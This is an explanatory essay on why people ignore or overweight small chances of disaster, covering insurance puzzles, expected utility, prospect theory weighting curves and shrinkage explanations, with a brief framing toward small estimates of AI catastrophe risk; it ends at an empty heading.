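# Why people ignore or overweight small chances of catastrophe, and how to treat small estimates of AI risk

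## Two opposite errors about rare events

People make two opposite errors about rare disasters. Sometimes they ignore a disaster, as if it could not happen, and sometimes they pay far more to avoid it than its probability warrants. Psychologists and economists have studied both errors for decades, mostly through laboratory gambles and records of insurance purchases. Their work is also relevant to the newer question of what to do with a small estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill a great many people.

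Suppose a couple with a house near a river declines flood insurance, then a week later buys an extended warranty on a new phone. These choices are puzzling because the couple could replace the phone out of a month's pay, while a flood could take most of what they own. If they dislike risk, they should want the flood policy first, and if they don't mind risk, they should buy neither.

Real customers choose much the same way. *Behavioral bias and the demand for bicycle and flood insurance* (Browne, Knoller and Richter, 2015) studied an insurer that sold flood cover and bicycle theft cover as additions to a homeowner's policy. Many more customers bought the bicycle cover. *Can Investment Views Explain Why People Insure Their Cell Phones* (Hofmann and Zweifel, 2024) calls the missing demand for cover against rare and very large losses the "catastrophe insurance puzzle".

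### Expected loss and the price of insurance

Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose the couple's house has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a flood that does $200,000 of damage. The expected loss is 0.001 × $200,000 = $200 a year. The couple will lose nothing in nearly every year and $200,000 in a flood year. The $200 is an average over many houses. An insurer with 100,000 such houses, on many different rivers, would pay for about 100 floods a year, or $20 million, which comes to $200 a house.

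An insurance premium is actuarially fair when it equals the expected loss covered, which here is $200. Insurers nearly always charge more because they have to pay for staff and offices.

The same calculation for the phone starts with its price, which Hofmann and Zweifel put at $790 on average in 2023. If the chance of a breakage within the year is 1 in 10 (an assumption for the example), the expected loss is $79. If the warranty costs $160, about half of that is margin, which is close to the 50–60% that Quartz's *Are extended warranties worth it* gives for some retailers. So the couple have paid twice the fair price for the warranty and, if the agent's offer was anywhere near $200, have turned down the other protection at about cost.

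Expected loss cannot be the whole standard, though, because it treats a dollar as equally important to someone who has plenty left and to someone who has just lost a house. Expected utility theory deals with this by replacing dollars with utility, a measure of how desirable an outcome is. As Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, sets it out, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

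EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

A rational chooser, on this theory, takes the option with the highest total.

In the theory, a risk-averse person prefers a sure sum to any gamble with the same expected value, and may give up some money for certainty. Someone who takes $450 for sure over a 50% chance of $1,000 gives up $50 on average. Mathematically, this corresponds to a utility function that flattens as wealth rises, so each extra dollar adds a little less utility than the last.

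The couple's case shows how much work risk aversion can do. Suppose that they own $250,000 in all, house included, and that their utility is the natural logarithm of their wealth, a common textbook choice. The highest flood premium P worth paying solves

ln(250,000 − P) = 0.999 × ln(250,000) + 0.001 × ln(50,000),

which gives P ≈ $402, about twice the fair premium. The same calculation for the phone gives $79.11. Risk aversion therefore justifies a large surcharge on flood cover and a surcharge of eleven cents on the warranty, because a loss of $790 hardly changes how much the couple's next dollar matters to them.

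Greater risk aversion alone probably doesn't explain the couple's behavior. Economists measure risk aversion with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. For the warranty to be worth $160 to the couple, their coefficient would have to be nearly 500. With that coefficient, they would also pay more than $199,000 to eliminate their 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood.

Collier, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes*, found a similar problem within a single contract. They studied more than 100,000 American households with flood insurance. They needed a coefficient of risk aversion of 139 to explain which deductible the households chose (the first part of a loss, which the owner pays), and one of 2.7 to explain how much cover they bought. They note that studies of large financial decisions typically find values of about 1 or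 a little higher.

Under expected utility theory, a risk-averse owner should insure the whole loss if the premium is fair, meaning equal to the expected loss. If the premium is higher, the owner should insure only part of the loss, unless the aversion to risk is extreme, a result the economist Jan Mossin published in 1968. Declining flood cover can therefore be sensible if the price is high enough, but it is much harder to defend when the price is near the expected loss. Kunreuther and Pauly (2001) observe in *Ignoring Disaster* that people frequently fail to insure against rare, large losses even on very favorable terms.

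The theory serves both as a standard for how people should choose and as a description of how they do choose, a distinction drawn in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. In *Prospect Theory*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) mainly criticized the theory as a description. They showed people pairs of gambles and found that the majority choices repeatedly broke the theory's rules.

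### Belief, weight and attention

We can't yet tell where the couple went wrong, or whether they did. If they think the phone has a 1 in 4 chance of breaking, their expected loss is about $198 and the warranty looks like a bargain. Their only mistake would then be their estimate of that chance, because the reasoning they based on it is sound.

People can overestimate or underestimate the probability of a rare event. *The Psychology of Tail Events* (Barberis, 2013), a short review of research on rare, high-impact events, reports that people asked to estimate the probability of such an event tend to overestimate it. Barberis also gives a counterexample from before 2008, when most people seem to have thought that a financial collapse like the one that followed was highly improbable.

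People who know a probability accurately may still let it count for more or less than its face value when they make a choice. The influence that an outcome has on a choice is its decision weight. For example, someone can know that a coin is fair and still let the chance of winning count for less than one half when deciding whether to bet. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility, uses a curve to convert probabilities into decision weights. Overweighting means giving an outcome a decision weight above its probability. It is easy to confuse overweighting with overestimation, since both push people toward buying insurance.

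The two can also compound. In an example from Barberis, an event has a true probability of 0.001, but a person judges it to be 0.002 and then gives it an even higher decision weight. For the couple's house, the mistaken belief alone would raise their estimate of the expected loss from $200 to $400. If they then gave the flood a weight of, say, 0.01, they would act as though floods cost them $2,000 a year.

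In laboratory experiments, researchers can isolate the weight people give to a small chance by telling them the probabilities, which rules out mistaken beliefs. Insurance records rarely make this possible. A homeowner who picks a low deductible may be overestimating the chance of a claim or overweighting a chance he judges correctly, and he buys the same policy either way. Accurate statistics can correct an overestimate, but not overweighting by someone who already accepts the statistics. Barberis adds that overestimation is plainly a mistake, but that overweighting is less clearly one, because a person might stand by the extra weight on reflection.

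People must consider an event before they can form a belief about its probability or give that probability weight in a decision. The couple may never have thought about floods, or they may have thought about them briefly, judged them too unlikely to matter, and dropped the subject. Probability then plays no further part in their decision, and they seem to get nothing for the $200 premium. Stefánsson uses "unawareness" for a more severe condition, in which a person does not know all the possible outcomes or all the circumstances that could cause them.

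Ignoring a small risk is sometimes reasonable. Finding out the chance of a flood and comparing policies takes time and effort, and Kunreuther and Pauly suggest that this effort helps explain why people who otherwise maximize expected utility don't buy insurance. Their explanation is more persuasive for a trivial hazard than for the loss of a house.

Hofmann and Zweifel point out that a person may overestimate a small probability and still do nothing, because the inflated figure remains very low. The couple might believe that their chance of a flood is 1 in 500, twice the true figure, and still ignore it. A survey of their beliefs would show that they exaggerate the danger, even though they haven't insured against it.

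### Ignored or overweighted

Kahneman and Tversky saw that prospect theory had trouble with extreme probabilities. They wrote that people have a limited ability to comprehend these probabilities, so "highly unlikely events are either ignored or overweighted". Both responses are errors by the standard of expected utility, but they lead to opposite behavior, and the remark doesn't let us predict which will occur. That makes it hard to prove wrong, since it fits people who buy no flood insurance as well as people who spend too much on it.

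Both errors are easy to find at the same probability. In the experiments that Barberis describes, people typically prefer a 0.001 chance of $5,000 to a certain $5, but they also prefer paying $5 to facing a 0.001 chance of losing $5,000. Risk aversion could explain why they pay to avoid the loss, but not why they take the gamble, which amounts to buying a lottery ticket. Overweighting the small chance explains both. Yet the couple would not pay the fair premium to insure their house against a flood, which also has a 0.001 chance of happening.

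One person can respond in both ways to similar dangers. Stefánsson discusses whether there is any probability of death, however small, that someone would accept for an otherwise certain £10. Many people think there is none. Yet the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, which also means accepting a small chance of death for £10. Plausibly, the wording of the question draws their attention to death, which hardly comes to mind when they cross the street.

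The 1979 remark leaves open which of the two responses occurs in a given case. More than thirty years later, Barberis listed a version of this question among the field's unsolved problems. He wrote that people sometimes overestimate the probability of rare events and sometimes underestimate it, and that researchers needed to learn whether this variation is random or whether particular circumstances favor one error over the other.

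### A scale of small probabilities

Probabilities such as 0.001 and 0.00001 are hard to tell apart intuitively. For each probability, the table gives an event that is roughly that likely, in most cases a simple guessing game or a run of coin tosses, and the expected loss when $200,000 is at stake. The flood entry comes from Collier and colleagues, who studied households in areas where the US Federal Emergency Management Agency puts the chance of a flood at 1% a year or more.

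| Probability | Percentage | A chance of about this size | Expected loss on $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | Guessing the last digit of a stranger's phone number | $20,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | A flood within the year at a house that just falls inside a US high-risk zone | $2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Ten heads in a row with a fair coin | $200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | Guessing a random four-digit PIN at the first try | $20 |
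| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | Winning a draw among everyone in a stadium of 100,000 | $2 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | Twenty heads in a row with a fair coin | 20 cents |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.00001% | Guessing a random seven-digit number at the first try | 2 cents |

Such a probability means little without a time period. A 1% chance of a flood each year becomes a 26% chance of at least one flood over a thirty-year mortgage, if the years are independent, and the couple's 1 in 1,000 becomes about 3%. The number of people exposed also matters. A 1 in 1 million yearly risk of death is slight for any one person, but in a country of 300 million it means 300 expected deaths a year.

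The chances in the table also differ in how people can know them. The probabilities for coins and random digits follow from how they work, and flood estimates can draw on records of past floods. Economists call a choice a decision under risk when the chooser knows the probabilities or can reasonably treat them as known. They call it a decision under uncertainty when the chooser knows what might happen but has no such probabilities. Stefánsson gives roulette as an example of risk and a bet on a soccer match as an example of uncertainty.

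The chance of disaster from AI is much harder to estimate than the outcome of the soccer match. AI catastrophe means mass death caused by AI, and AI extinction means the death of all or nearly all humans caused by AI. Surveys word their questions differently, which affects what the answers cover. Experts dispute the estimates because neither event has ever happened, so forecasters have no frequency to count. They must instead reason from arguments about how capable AI systems will become, how they will behave and how well people will control them, and forecasters who weigh those arguments differently reach very different numbers. There may also be routes to disaster, and safeguards against it, that nobody has thought of yet.

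## The probability weighting function

Prospect theory uses a curve called the probability weighting function, w(p), to turn probabilities into decision weights. Under expected utility theory, the curve would be a straight line with w(p) = p. In experiments, the typical curve lies above that line at low probabilities, crosses it at about one third, and then stays below it until certainty. People therefore give small chances more weight than their probabilities and large chances less. The curve is also steepest near its two ends. Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, describe an event as having greater impact when it turns impossibility into possibility than when it only makes a possibility more likely. Psychologists disagree about why the curve bends, but its general shape is less controversial, at least for the probabilities that experimenters usually test.

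### The 1979 version

Kahneman and Tversky based the first version of prospect theory largely on questionnaires they gave to students and university faculty. The choices were hypothetical and the sums were in Israeli pounds, when the median family took home about 3,000 a month.

In one pair of questions about very small chances, 73% of 66 people preferred a 0.001 chance of winning 6,000 pounds to a 0.002 chance of winning 3,000. When the same sums were losses, 70% preferred the 0.002 chance of losing 3,000, although both options had an expected loss of 6 pounds. If losing 6,000 pounds feels at most twice as bad as losing 3,000, these people must have given the 0.001 chance more than half the weight they gave the 0.002 chance.

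The theory divides a choice into two stages. In the first, called editing, people simplify their options and may discard an outcome that seems too unlikely to matter. They then evaluate the remaining options by multiplying the value of each outcome by its decision weight. Value depends on gains and losses from a reference point, such as what the person now owns, whereas in expected utility theory it usually depends on total wealth.

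Kahneman and Tversky drew their weighting curve with breaks near 0 and 1. They suggested that if people give an event any weight at all, there may be a minimum weight they can give it. On this view, people might drop a flood with a 1 in 100,000 chance during editing and give it no weight. If they kept it, they would give it at least the minimum weight, which is probably far more than 1 in 100,000.

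### Why the 1992 version ranks outcomes

The 1979 version had another problem, which appears when a gamble has many possible outcomes and each one is weighted separately. Suppose a homeowner will receive a repair bill of between $901 and $1,000, and each of the 100 whole-dollar amounts has a 1% chance. If a 1% chance always gets a weight of about 4%, the weights add up to about 400%, and the owner would rather pay $3,000 for certain than face a bill that cannot exceed $1,000.

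Larger probabilities cause the opposite problem. *Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2010) considers a gamble that pays either a fixed sum or slightly more. If it pays $100 or $101 with equal chances, and each chance gets a weight below one half, the gamble can seem worse than a sure $100, although it never pays less. Economists call the sure $100 a dominated option, and people hardly ever choose such an option when the comparison is obvious.

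Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, dealt with the problem by adopting an idea that the economist John Quiggin had published ten years earlier. They ranked the outcomes and applied the curve to cumulative probabilities, meaning the chance of a result at least as extreme as a given one. The new version is called cumulative prospect theory. For losses, its curve is

w(p) = p^d / (p^d + (1 − p)^d)^(1/d), with d = 0.69.

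If d were 1, w(p) would equal p. Lower values of d bend the curve more. For gains, Tversky and Kahneman estimated d at 0.61.

Suppose a house has a 1% chance of $10,000 of storm damage, a 1% chance of $5,000 of damage, and a 98% chance of none. The ranking starts with the worst loss, which has a weight of w(0.01), or 0.040 under the formula. The chance of losing at least $5,000 is 2%, and w(0.02) is 0.062. The weight of the $5,000 loss is the difference between these two values, about 0.023. The $10,000 loss therefore gets nearly twice the weight of the $5,000 loss, even though they are equally likely.

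Because each weight is the difference between two points on the same curve, the weights for the 100 repair bills now add up to 1. The $1,000 bill gets about 4% and the $901 bill gets about 5.5%, while a bill near the middle gets only about 0.6%. No one who weights outcomes this way will prefer a sure $3,000 bill. Barberis points out that the cumulative version overweights unlikely outcomes only if they are also extreme, whereas the 1979 version overweights all of them.

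Quiggin's method needs a continuous curve, so, as al-Nowaihi and Dhami explain, Tversky and Kahneman had to give up the editing stage that produced the breaks at the ends. Without that stage, the theory could no longer represent someone who ignores a tiny chance. Tversky and Kahneman knew that the smooth curve was doubtful for such chances, and wrote in the same paper that very small probabilities can be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether".

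### What the model's buyer pays for insurance

Suppose someone has a 1% chance of losing $10,000 and can buy insurance that covers the full loss. The expected loss, and so the fair premium, is $100. The most this person would pay under the model also depends on the value function, which describes how bad a loss of each size feels. In the 1992 version of the model, a loss of x dollars has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88.

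The 2.25 represents loss aversion, people's tendency to mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. It makes no difference here, because the premium and the damage are both losses. With a weight of 0.0397 for the 1% chance, the highest acceptable premium P solves

P^0.88 = 0.0397 × 10,000^0.88,

so P = 10,000 × 0.0397^(1/0.88), or about $256.

Based on the probability weight alone, the buyer would pay $397. The exponent of 0.88 lowers this because, in the model, losing $10,000 feels only about 58 times as bad as losing $100, even though the loss is 100 times as large. The buyer still pays more than two and a half times the fair price. An expected utility maximizer with $250,000 and logarithmic utility would pay about $102.

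### The fourfold pattern

A curve with this shape leads people to avoid risk in some situations and seek it in others. Tversky and Kahneman called this the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. The table gives an example of each part from their experiment, with the sure sum that the median participant valued the same as the gamble.

| Gamble | Expected value | Median sure equivalent | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
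| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | Seeks risk |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | Avoids risk |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | Avoids risk |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | Seeks risk |

The choice in the first row resembles buying a lottery ticket, and the choice in the third resembles buying insurance. In the last row, people turn down a sure loss of $90 and hope for the 5% chance of losing nothing.

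The value function makes large losses feel less than proportionally bad, which favors taking a small chance of a large loss. Overweighting that chance favors buying insurance instead, and it has the stronger effect in the 1992 estimates. The model would therefore predict less insurance if the curve stopped overweighting at some low probability.

Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford who had no special training in decision theory, and each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer showed a gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second set of seven amounts then narrowed down where the student switched between the two. The main analysis covered 28 gambles with gains and 28 with losses.

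Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts of the pattern. The other three departed from it when the chance of loss was small, mostly preferring to run the risk. Three people are too few to tell us much about the population, but their choices show that a curve fitted to medians can misdescribe an individual even at probabilities of 1% to 10%.

The students' answers were also quite noisy. When students saw the same gamble again in a later session, their two answers had an average correlation of only 0.55. Nor did the students show a general trait of risk aversion. For instance, how a student treated small chances of winning barely predicted how the same student would treat large chances of losing.

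The students received a flat fee of $25 whatever they chose, so real stakes might have made them more careful. Tversky and Kahneman respond by citing an experiment that Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata ran with master's students in Beijing. In its best-paid condition, participants earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session, but they still priced a 5% chance of winning at about three times its expected value. This is good evidence that overweighting persists when stakes are high, although the experiment involved gains, and 5% was the lowest probability tested.

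### Extending the curve below 1%

Other researchers have proposed different formulas for the same general shape. The best known is from Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a), with a between 0 and 1.

Here ln is the natural logarithm and exp is its inverse. When a equals 1, the formula reduces to the straight line w(p) = p, and lower values of a bend the curve more. For any a below 1, the curve crosses that line at p = 1/e, or about 0.37.

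Prelec derived his formula from assumptions about preferences, whereas the 1992 formula was chosen mainly because it fitted well. His main assumption, compound invariance, concerns what happens when a person must win several times in a row to get a prize. Suppose someone is indifferent between a sure $10,000 and a coin toss for $30,000, and also between a coin toss for $10,000 and a 1 in 6 chance of $30,000. If the person must win every gamble twice, the 1 in 2 chances become 1 in 4 and the 1 in 6 chance becomes 1 in 36. The $10,000 prize is then changed to an amount that makes the person indifferent between receiving it for sure and having a 1 in 4 chance of $30,000. Prelec assumes that the person will also be indifferent between a 1 in 4 chance of that new amount and a 1 in 36 chance of $30,000.

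He also wanted the curve to capture the feeling that two chances in a million are hardly different from one. In his formula, the relative difference between the weights of two such chances shrinks toward zero as the chances get smaller, so a person who weights them this way ends up comparing only the sizes of the prizes or losses.

The two formulas give similar weights for a 1 in 10 chance but diverge quickly for smaller chances. The table uses d = 0.69 for the 1992 formula and a = 0.65 for Prelec's, the value he used to plot his curve down to a chance of one in a million.

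| Probability | Weight, 1992 formula | Multiple of the probability | Weight, Prelec's formula | Multiple of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 17% | 1.7 | 18% | 1.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.0% | 4.0 | 6.7% | 6.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.84% | 8.4 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17% | 17 | 1.4% | 145 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.035% | 35 | 0.75% | 750 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0072% | 72 | 0.40% | 4,000 |

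Making a very rare event ten times rarer cuts its weight to about a fifth under the 1992 formula, but only to about a half under Prelec's in the lower rows. Both weights fall more slowly than the probability, so the multiples (weight divided by probability) grow without limit.

The figures for one in a million are extrapolations. Tversky and Kahneman tested no probability below 1%, and they claimed a reasonably good fit only between 5% and 95%. Only two of their gambles combined a 1% chance of a loss with a 99% chance of nothing. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equal to a sure loss of $3, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as equal to a sure loss of $14. These are 1.5 and 3.5 times the expected losses. The fitted model gives about $5 and $10, so it misses both answers by a fair margin even within the range of probabilities they tested.

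The hypothetical questions of 1979 go down to 1 in 1,000, where the majority choices are consistent with overweighting, but one in a million is a thousand times smaller. The multiples of 72 and 4,000 differ because of the choice of formula and its parameter. We cannot determine from the data above 1% which multiple is closer to the truth, or whether people overweight a one-in-a-million chance at all.

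These formulas have odd consequences for insurance. The couple by the river face a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $200,000 flood, so the fair premium is $200. If we keep the exponent of 0.88, the 1992 formula implies that they would pay up to about $877. If the chance were one in a million, the fair premium would be 20 cents, but they would pay up to about $4 according to the 1992 formula and about $380 according to Prelec's.

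Both curves imply that people will pay the largest markup over the fair price for cover against the rarest losses. Yet researchers often find that people lose interest in insurance as a loss becomes rarer, even when the expected loss stays the same. al-Nowaihi and Dhami conclude that this behavior is harder to explain with the standard weighting functions than with expected utility theory, which at least implies that people offered a fair premium will buy full cover whether the loss is rare or common.

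### A curve that lets tiny chances fade

al-Nowaihi and Dhami propose a composite function that overweights ordinary small probabilities and underweights extremely small ones. They build it by joining three pieces of a more general version of Prelec's formula,

w(p) = exp(−b(−ln p)^a),

where b is a second positive parameter. The middle piece has a below 1 and behaves like the usual curve. The pieces at the two ends have a above 1, which reverses the bend. Near zero the weight then shrinks faster than the probability does, so that it becomes negligible, and near 1 the curve treats an almost certain event as practically certain.

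An invented example shows how sharp the change can be. Suppose that the middle piece is Prelec's curve with a = 0.65 and b = 1, and that a lower piece with a = 3 takes over below 1 in 1,000, with b set so that the two meet. A 1 in 1,000 chance then gets a weight of about 30 times its probability, a 1 in 10,000 chance gets about 2.4 times its probability, and a 1 in 100,000 chance gets less than 1% of its probability. Someone with this curve would eagerly insure against the first risk and hardly notice the third.

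This restores something like the editing stage without bringing back dominated choices, since the curve is continuous and one can still apply it to ranked outcomes. The function is also more flexible, so it is easier to fit to whatever people do. The theory doesn't determine where the join should be, and in the example it could just as well have been at 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Researchers have to estimate its position from choices about very small probabilities, where data are scarce.

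Some of the behavior that al-Nowaihi and Dhami cite in favor of their function has other explanations. They argue that drivers who run red lights or talk on the phone are ignoring a small chance of a terrible accident. But nobody has told these drivers the probability, and a driver who overestimates his own skill may think a crash is much less likely than it is. He may then give that mistaken estimate its full weight, or more.

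A single curve also fits a divided population poorly. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami mention evidence that some people disregard a loss once its probability is low enough, while others focus on the size of the loss. If half of a group ignores a risk and the other half pays ten times the fair premium, a curve fitted to the group's average will show moderate overweighting, which matches neither half. Estimating a separate curve for each type of person would be better.

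### Overestimation followed by overweighting

Outside the laboratory, people seldom know the probability of an event, so the weighting function applies to their estimate of it. Using a framework from Craig Fox and Amos Tversky, Barberis explains that if people overestimate the probability of a rare event, they then overweight an estimate that is already too high.

Under the 1992 formula, a flood with a 0.001 chance has a weight of 0.0084 if the owner knows that chance. If the owner believes the chance is 0.002, the weight rises to 0.0135, so the two errors together give the flood more than 13 times its proper weight. Doubling the believed probability raises the weight by only about 60%, because the curve is insensitive to differences between small chances. This suggests that correcting the owner's belief would only partly fix the problem, since the flood would still have more than eight times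 its proper weight.

Barberis also collects evidence from markets. Some shares, like lottery tickets, offer a small chance of an enormous gain. If investors overweight that chance, they should pay too much for such shares and earn less on them, and several studies have found lower average returns. He offers a similar explanation for why few retired people buy annuities, which pay an income for life. A buyer who dies soon afterwards gets back much less than they paid, and overweighting this unlikely outcome makes the annuity look like a poor deal.

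In each case, people may be overestimating the probability rather than overweighting it. Barberis mentions one indirect piece of evidence for overweighting. Alok Kumar, Jeremy Page and Oliver Spalt found a stronger taste for lottery-like investments in Catholic regions of the United States than in Protestant ones. Barberis suggests that these investments attract people in both regions, but more people in Protestant regions resist them because Protestants disapprove of gambling. This evidence is suggestive at best, because investors in the two regions could also have different beliefs.

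### Replications and differences between people

The general shape has held up well since 1992. Gonzalez and Wu (1999), in *On the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function*, asked ten graduate students to price 165 gambles that offered gains, and estimated the weights without assuming a formula. The median results again showed overweighting of small probabilities and underweighting of large ones. The lowest probability they tested was also 1%.

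They found large differences between the students and described these differences in terms of curvature and elevation. Curvature reflects how poorly a person distinguishes between probabilities in the middle of the range. Elevation is the overall height of the curve, which for gains reflects how attractive the person finds gambling. The one-parameter formulas cannot separate the two, so a person who simply dislikes gambles may appear unusually insensitive to probability when these formulas are used.

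Two larger projects tested whether the findings extend beyond a few universities. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision Under Risk*, gave the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with the sums adjusted to local currencies. They replicated the results for 94% of the questions, though often with smaller majorities. The original findings are therefore unlikely to be a fluke or a peculiarity of Israeli students. Because the project reused the old questions, it did not test chances below 1 in 1,000.

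In *All Over the Map*, L'Haridon and Vieider (2019) estimated weighting curves for 2,939 students in 30 countries. They found the typical insensitivity to probability in every country, but its strength varied considerably between countries and between people.

Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters*, combined estimates from more than 160 papers. The average curve has the familiar shape, but the estimates vary enormously between studies, and features of the experiments, such as how researchers elicited choices, best predict that variation. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a figure like 0.69 as a constant of human psychology. A modest change in d matters little at a probability of 10% but a great deal at one in a million. If d were 0.61, the value Tversky and Kahneman found for gains, the weight given to a one-in-a-million chance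 would be about 219 times its probability instead of 72 times.

### Does rank matter?

In *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) challenged the idea that probability weights depend on how outcomes are ranked. They used lotteries with three possible prizes and asked how much of one prize people would give up for a small increase in another. They then changed the third prize enough to alter its rank, while keeping all the probabilities the same. If weights depend on rank, this change should affect how much of the first prize people would give up for more of the second.

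Bernheim and Sprenger found that the terms hardly changed, whereas they calculate that standard versions of the theory predict a change about ten times as large as any they observed. They also confirmed that participants did not weight probabilities linearly, which rules out the simplest defence of the theory. Yet participants did not make the dominated choices that would be expected if they weighted each probability separately. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike complexity and value a lottery less when it has more possible outcomes.

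Peter Wakker and other researchers have defended the cumulative theory, pointing to earlier experiments in which rank did make a difference. They also object that the task allows a shortcut. Both lotteries in each comparison contain the same third prize, so an obvious strategy is to ignore it and compare the rest. A person who does this will ignore the prize's rank, even if rank affects their weights in other choices. The objection is plausible, since Kahneman and Tversky observed in 1979 that people tend to discard what the options have in common. But people may use the same shortcut outside the laboratory, in which case the theory would describe many real choices badly too.

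The dispute matters most for gambles with several outcomes, such as a share portfolio or a house that a storm could damage to different degrees. If there is only one possible loss and otherwise nothing happens, there is nothing to rank, so the 1979 and 1992 versions both give the loss a weight of w(p). The price of insuring against the loss then depends on that weight.

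## Explanations of the weighting curve

Suppose two homeowners each pay $800 a year to insure against a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $200,000 flood. The first understands the odds and thinks $800 is a reasonable price for not worrying every time the river rises. The second has no real sense of the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The same weighting curve could describe both, but only the second is making a mistake. A clearer explanation of the odds might lead her to look for a cheaper policy.

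Researchers disagree about which homeowner is more typical. If the curve reflects a preference, an adviser has little reason to correct it, just as he has little reason to talk a client out of disliking risk. If it reflects confusion, people would probably choose differently with better information or more time, and a company that profits from the curve is profiting from their errors.

Giving small chances extra weight could be a preference, if people enjoy hoping for a jackpot or hate living with a threat. *Loss Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function* (Rablen, 2023) offers an interpretation of this kind, using a model in which people can be optimistic or pessimistic about a gamble. But several experiments suggest that the curve changes substantially with how the odds are written down, which a settled preference should not do.

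### Shrinkage toward an expectation

The main alternative explanation is that people think about probabilities imprecisely. Someone who reads that a gamble has a 5% chance of paying $20 has to turn this figure into a sense of what the gamble is worth, and the result is vague. The chance might feel like 3% one day and 8% another. Because her impression is unreliable, she also relies on what she would have guessed before thinking about this gamble, which statisticians call a prior. Her answer falls between the impression and the prior, and it moves closer to the prior as the impression gets vaguer.

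Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, write this as

average answer = λ × a + (1 − λ) × d,

where a is the answer she would give if she could think without error, d is her default answer, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as her thinking gets noisier. They estimate that the default for gambles like this one is about 43% of the prize. If λ is 0.8 and she is neutral toward risk, she values the 5% chance at 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 43% = 12.6% of the prize, or $2.52 instead of $1. She values a 95% chance at 84.6% of the prize, or $16.92 instead of $19. She therefore seems to like long shots and to dislike near-certainties, although she has no feelings about either.

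Shrinking toward a prior reduces a person's average error if the prior is a good guide to the probabilities she usually encounters. It becomes a problem when she faces an unusual probability, such as that of a rare disaster.

Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, describe the shrinkage on a different scale. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 1% chance has odds of 1 to 99. Log odds are the natural logarithm of this ratio, Lo(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). Their formula for the distorted probability π is

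Lo(π) = γ × Lo(p) + (1 − γ) × Lo(p₀).

The slope γ measures how well a person's answers follow the true probability, and p₀ is the anchor toward which the answers shrink. A slope of 1 means no distortion, and a slope of 0 means the person always answers p₀.

Suppose a person's slope is 0.6 and their anchor is 50%. The log odds of 50% are zero, so the second term disappears. The log odds of 1% are ln(1/99), or −4.60, and multiplying by 0.6 gives −2.76. Converting back to a probability gives 1 / (1 + e^2.76), so this person treats a stated 1% chance as about 6%. By the same calculation, they treat 99% as about 94%. If we move the anchor to one third, where laboratory curves usually cross the straight line, the 1% chance becomes about 4.6%, close to the 4.0% from the 1992 formula.

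Zhang and Maloney found very similar distortions in many tasks that involve perception or movement. In one common task, people look at a field of black and white dots and estimate what percentage are black. They tend to overestimate small percentages and underestimate large ones, though a few people do the reverse. A preference can't explain these errors, because nobody has a reason to want more black dots. The similarity makes it plausible that the distortions in gambles have the same cause, but doesn't prove it, since different processes can produce curves of the same shape.

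### Judged causes of death

Shrinkage could also explain why people misjudge how common various dangers are. For *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. They gave participants one figure as a guide, such as the roughly 50,000 people killed each year in motor vehicle accidents. Participants overestimated deaths from rare causes, such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated deaths from common ones, such as stroke and diabetes. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* notes that the most common cause kills about a million times as many people as the rarest. The participants' estimates covered a much narrower range.

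For example, suppose people have a rough idea that a typical cause kills 1,000 people a year, and their estimates move only halfway from there to the truth, measured in factors of ten. If a cause kills 10 people, they will guess 100. If it kills 100,000, they will guess 10,000. They overestimate the rare danger tenfold and underestimate the common one by the same factor, without any special fear of the rare one.

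Nobody had told the participants the true frequencies, so this is overestimation and not overweighting, but imprecise thinking could cause both.

Another result fits the idea of a prior. When the researchers gave a smaller guide figure, about 1,000 deaths from electrocution, people also gave lower estimates for the other causes. But shrinkage alone can't explain all the results, because it narrows the gaps between causes without changing their order, and people sometimes got the order wrong. Many thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which in fact killed about 20 times as many. News coverage probably contributed, since tornadoes are in the news far more often than asthma.

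### People who know they are unsure

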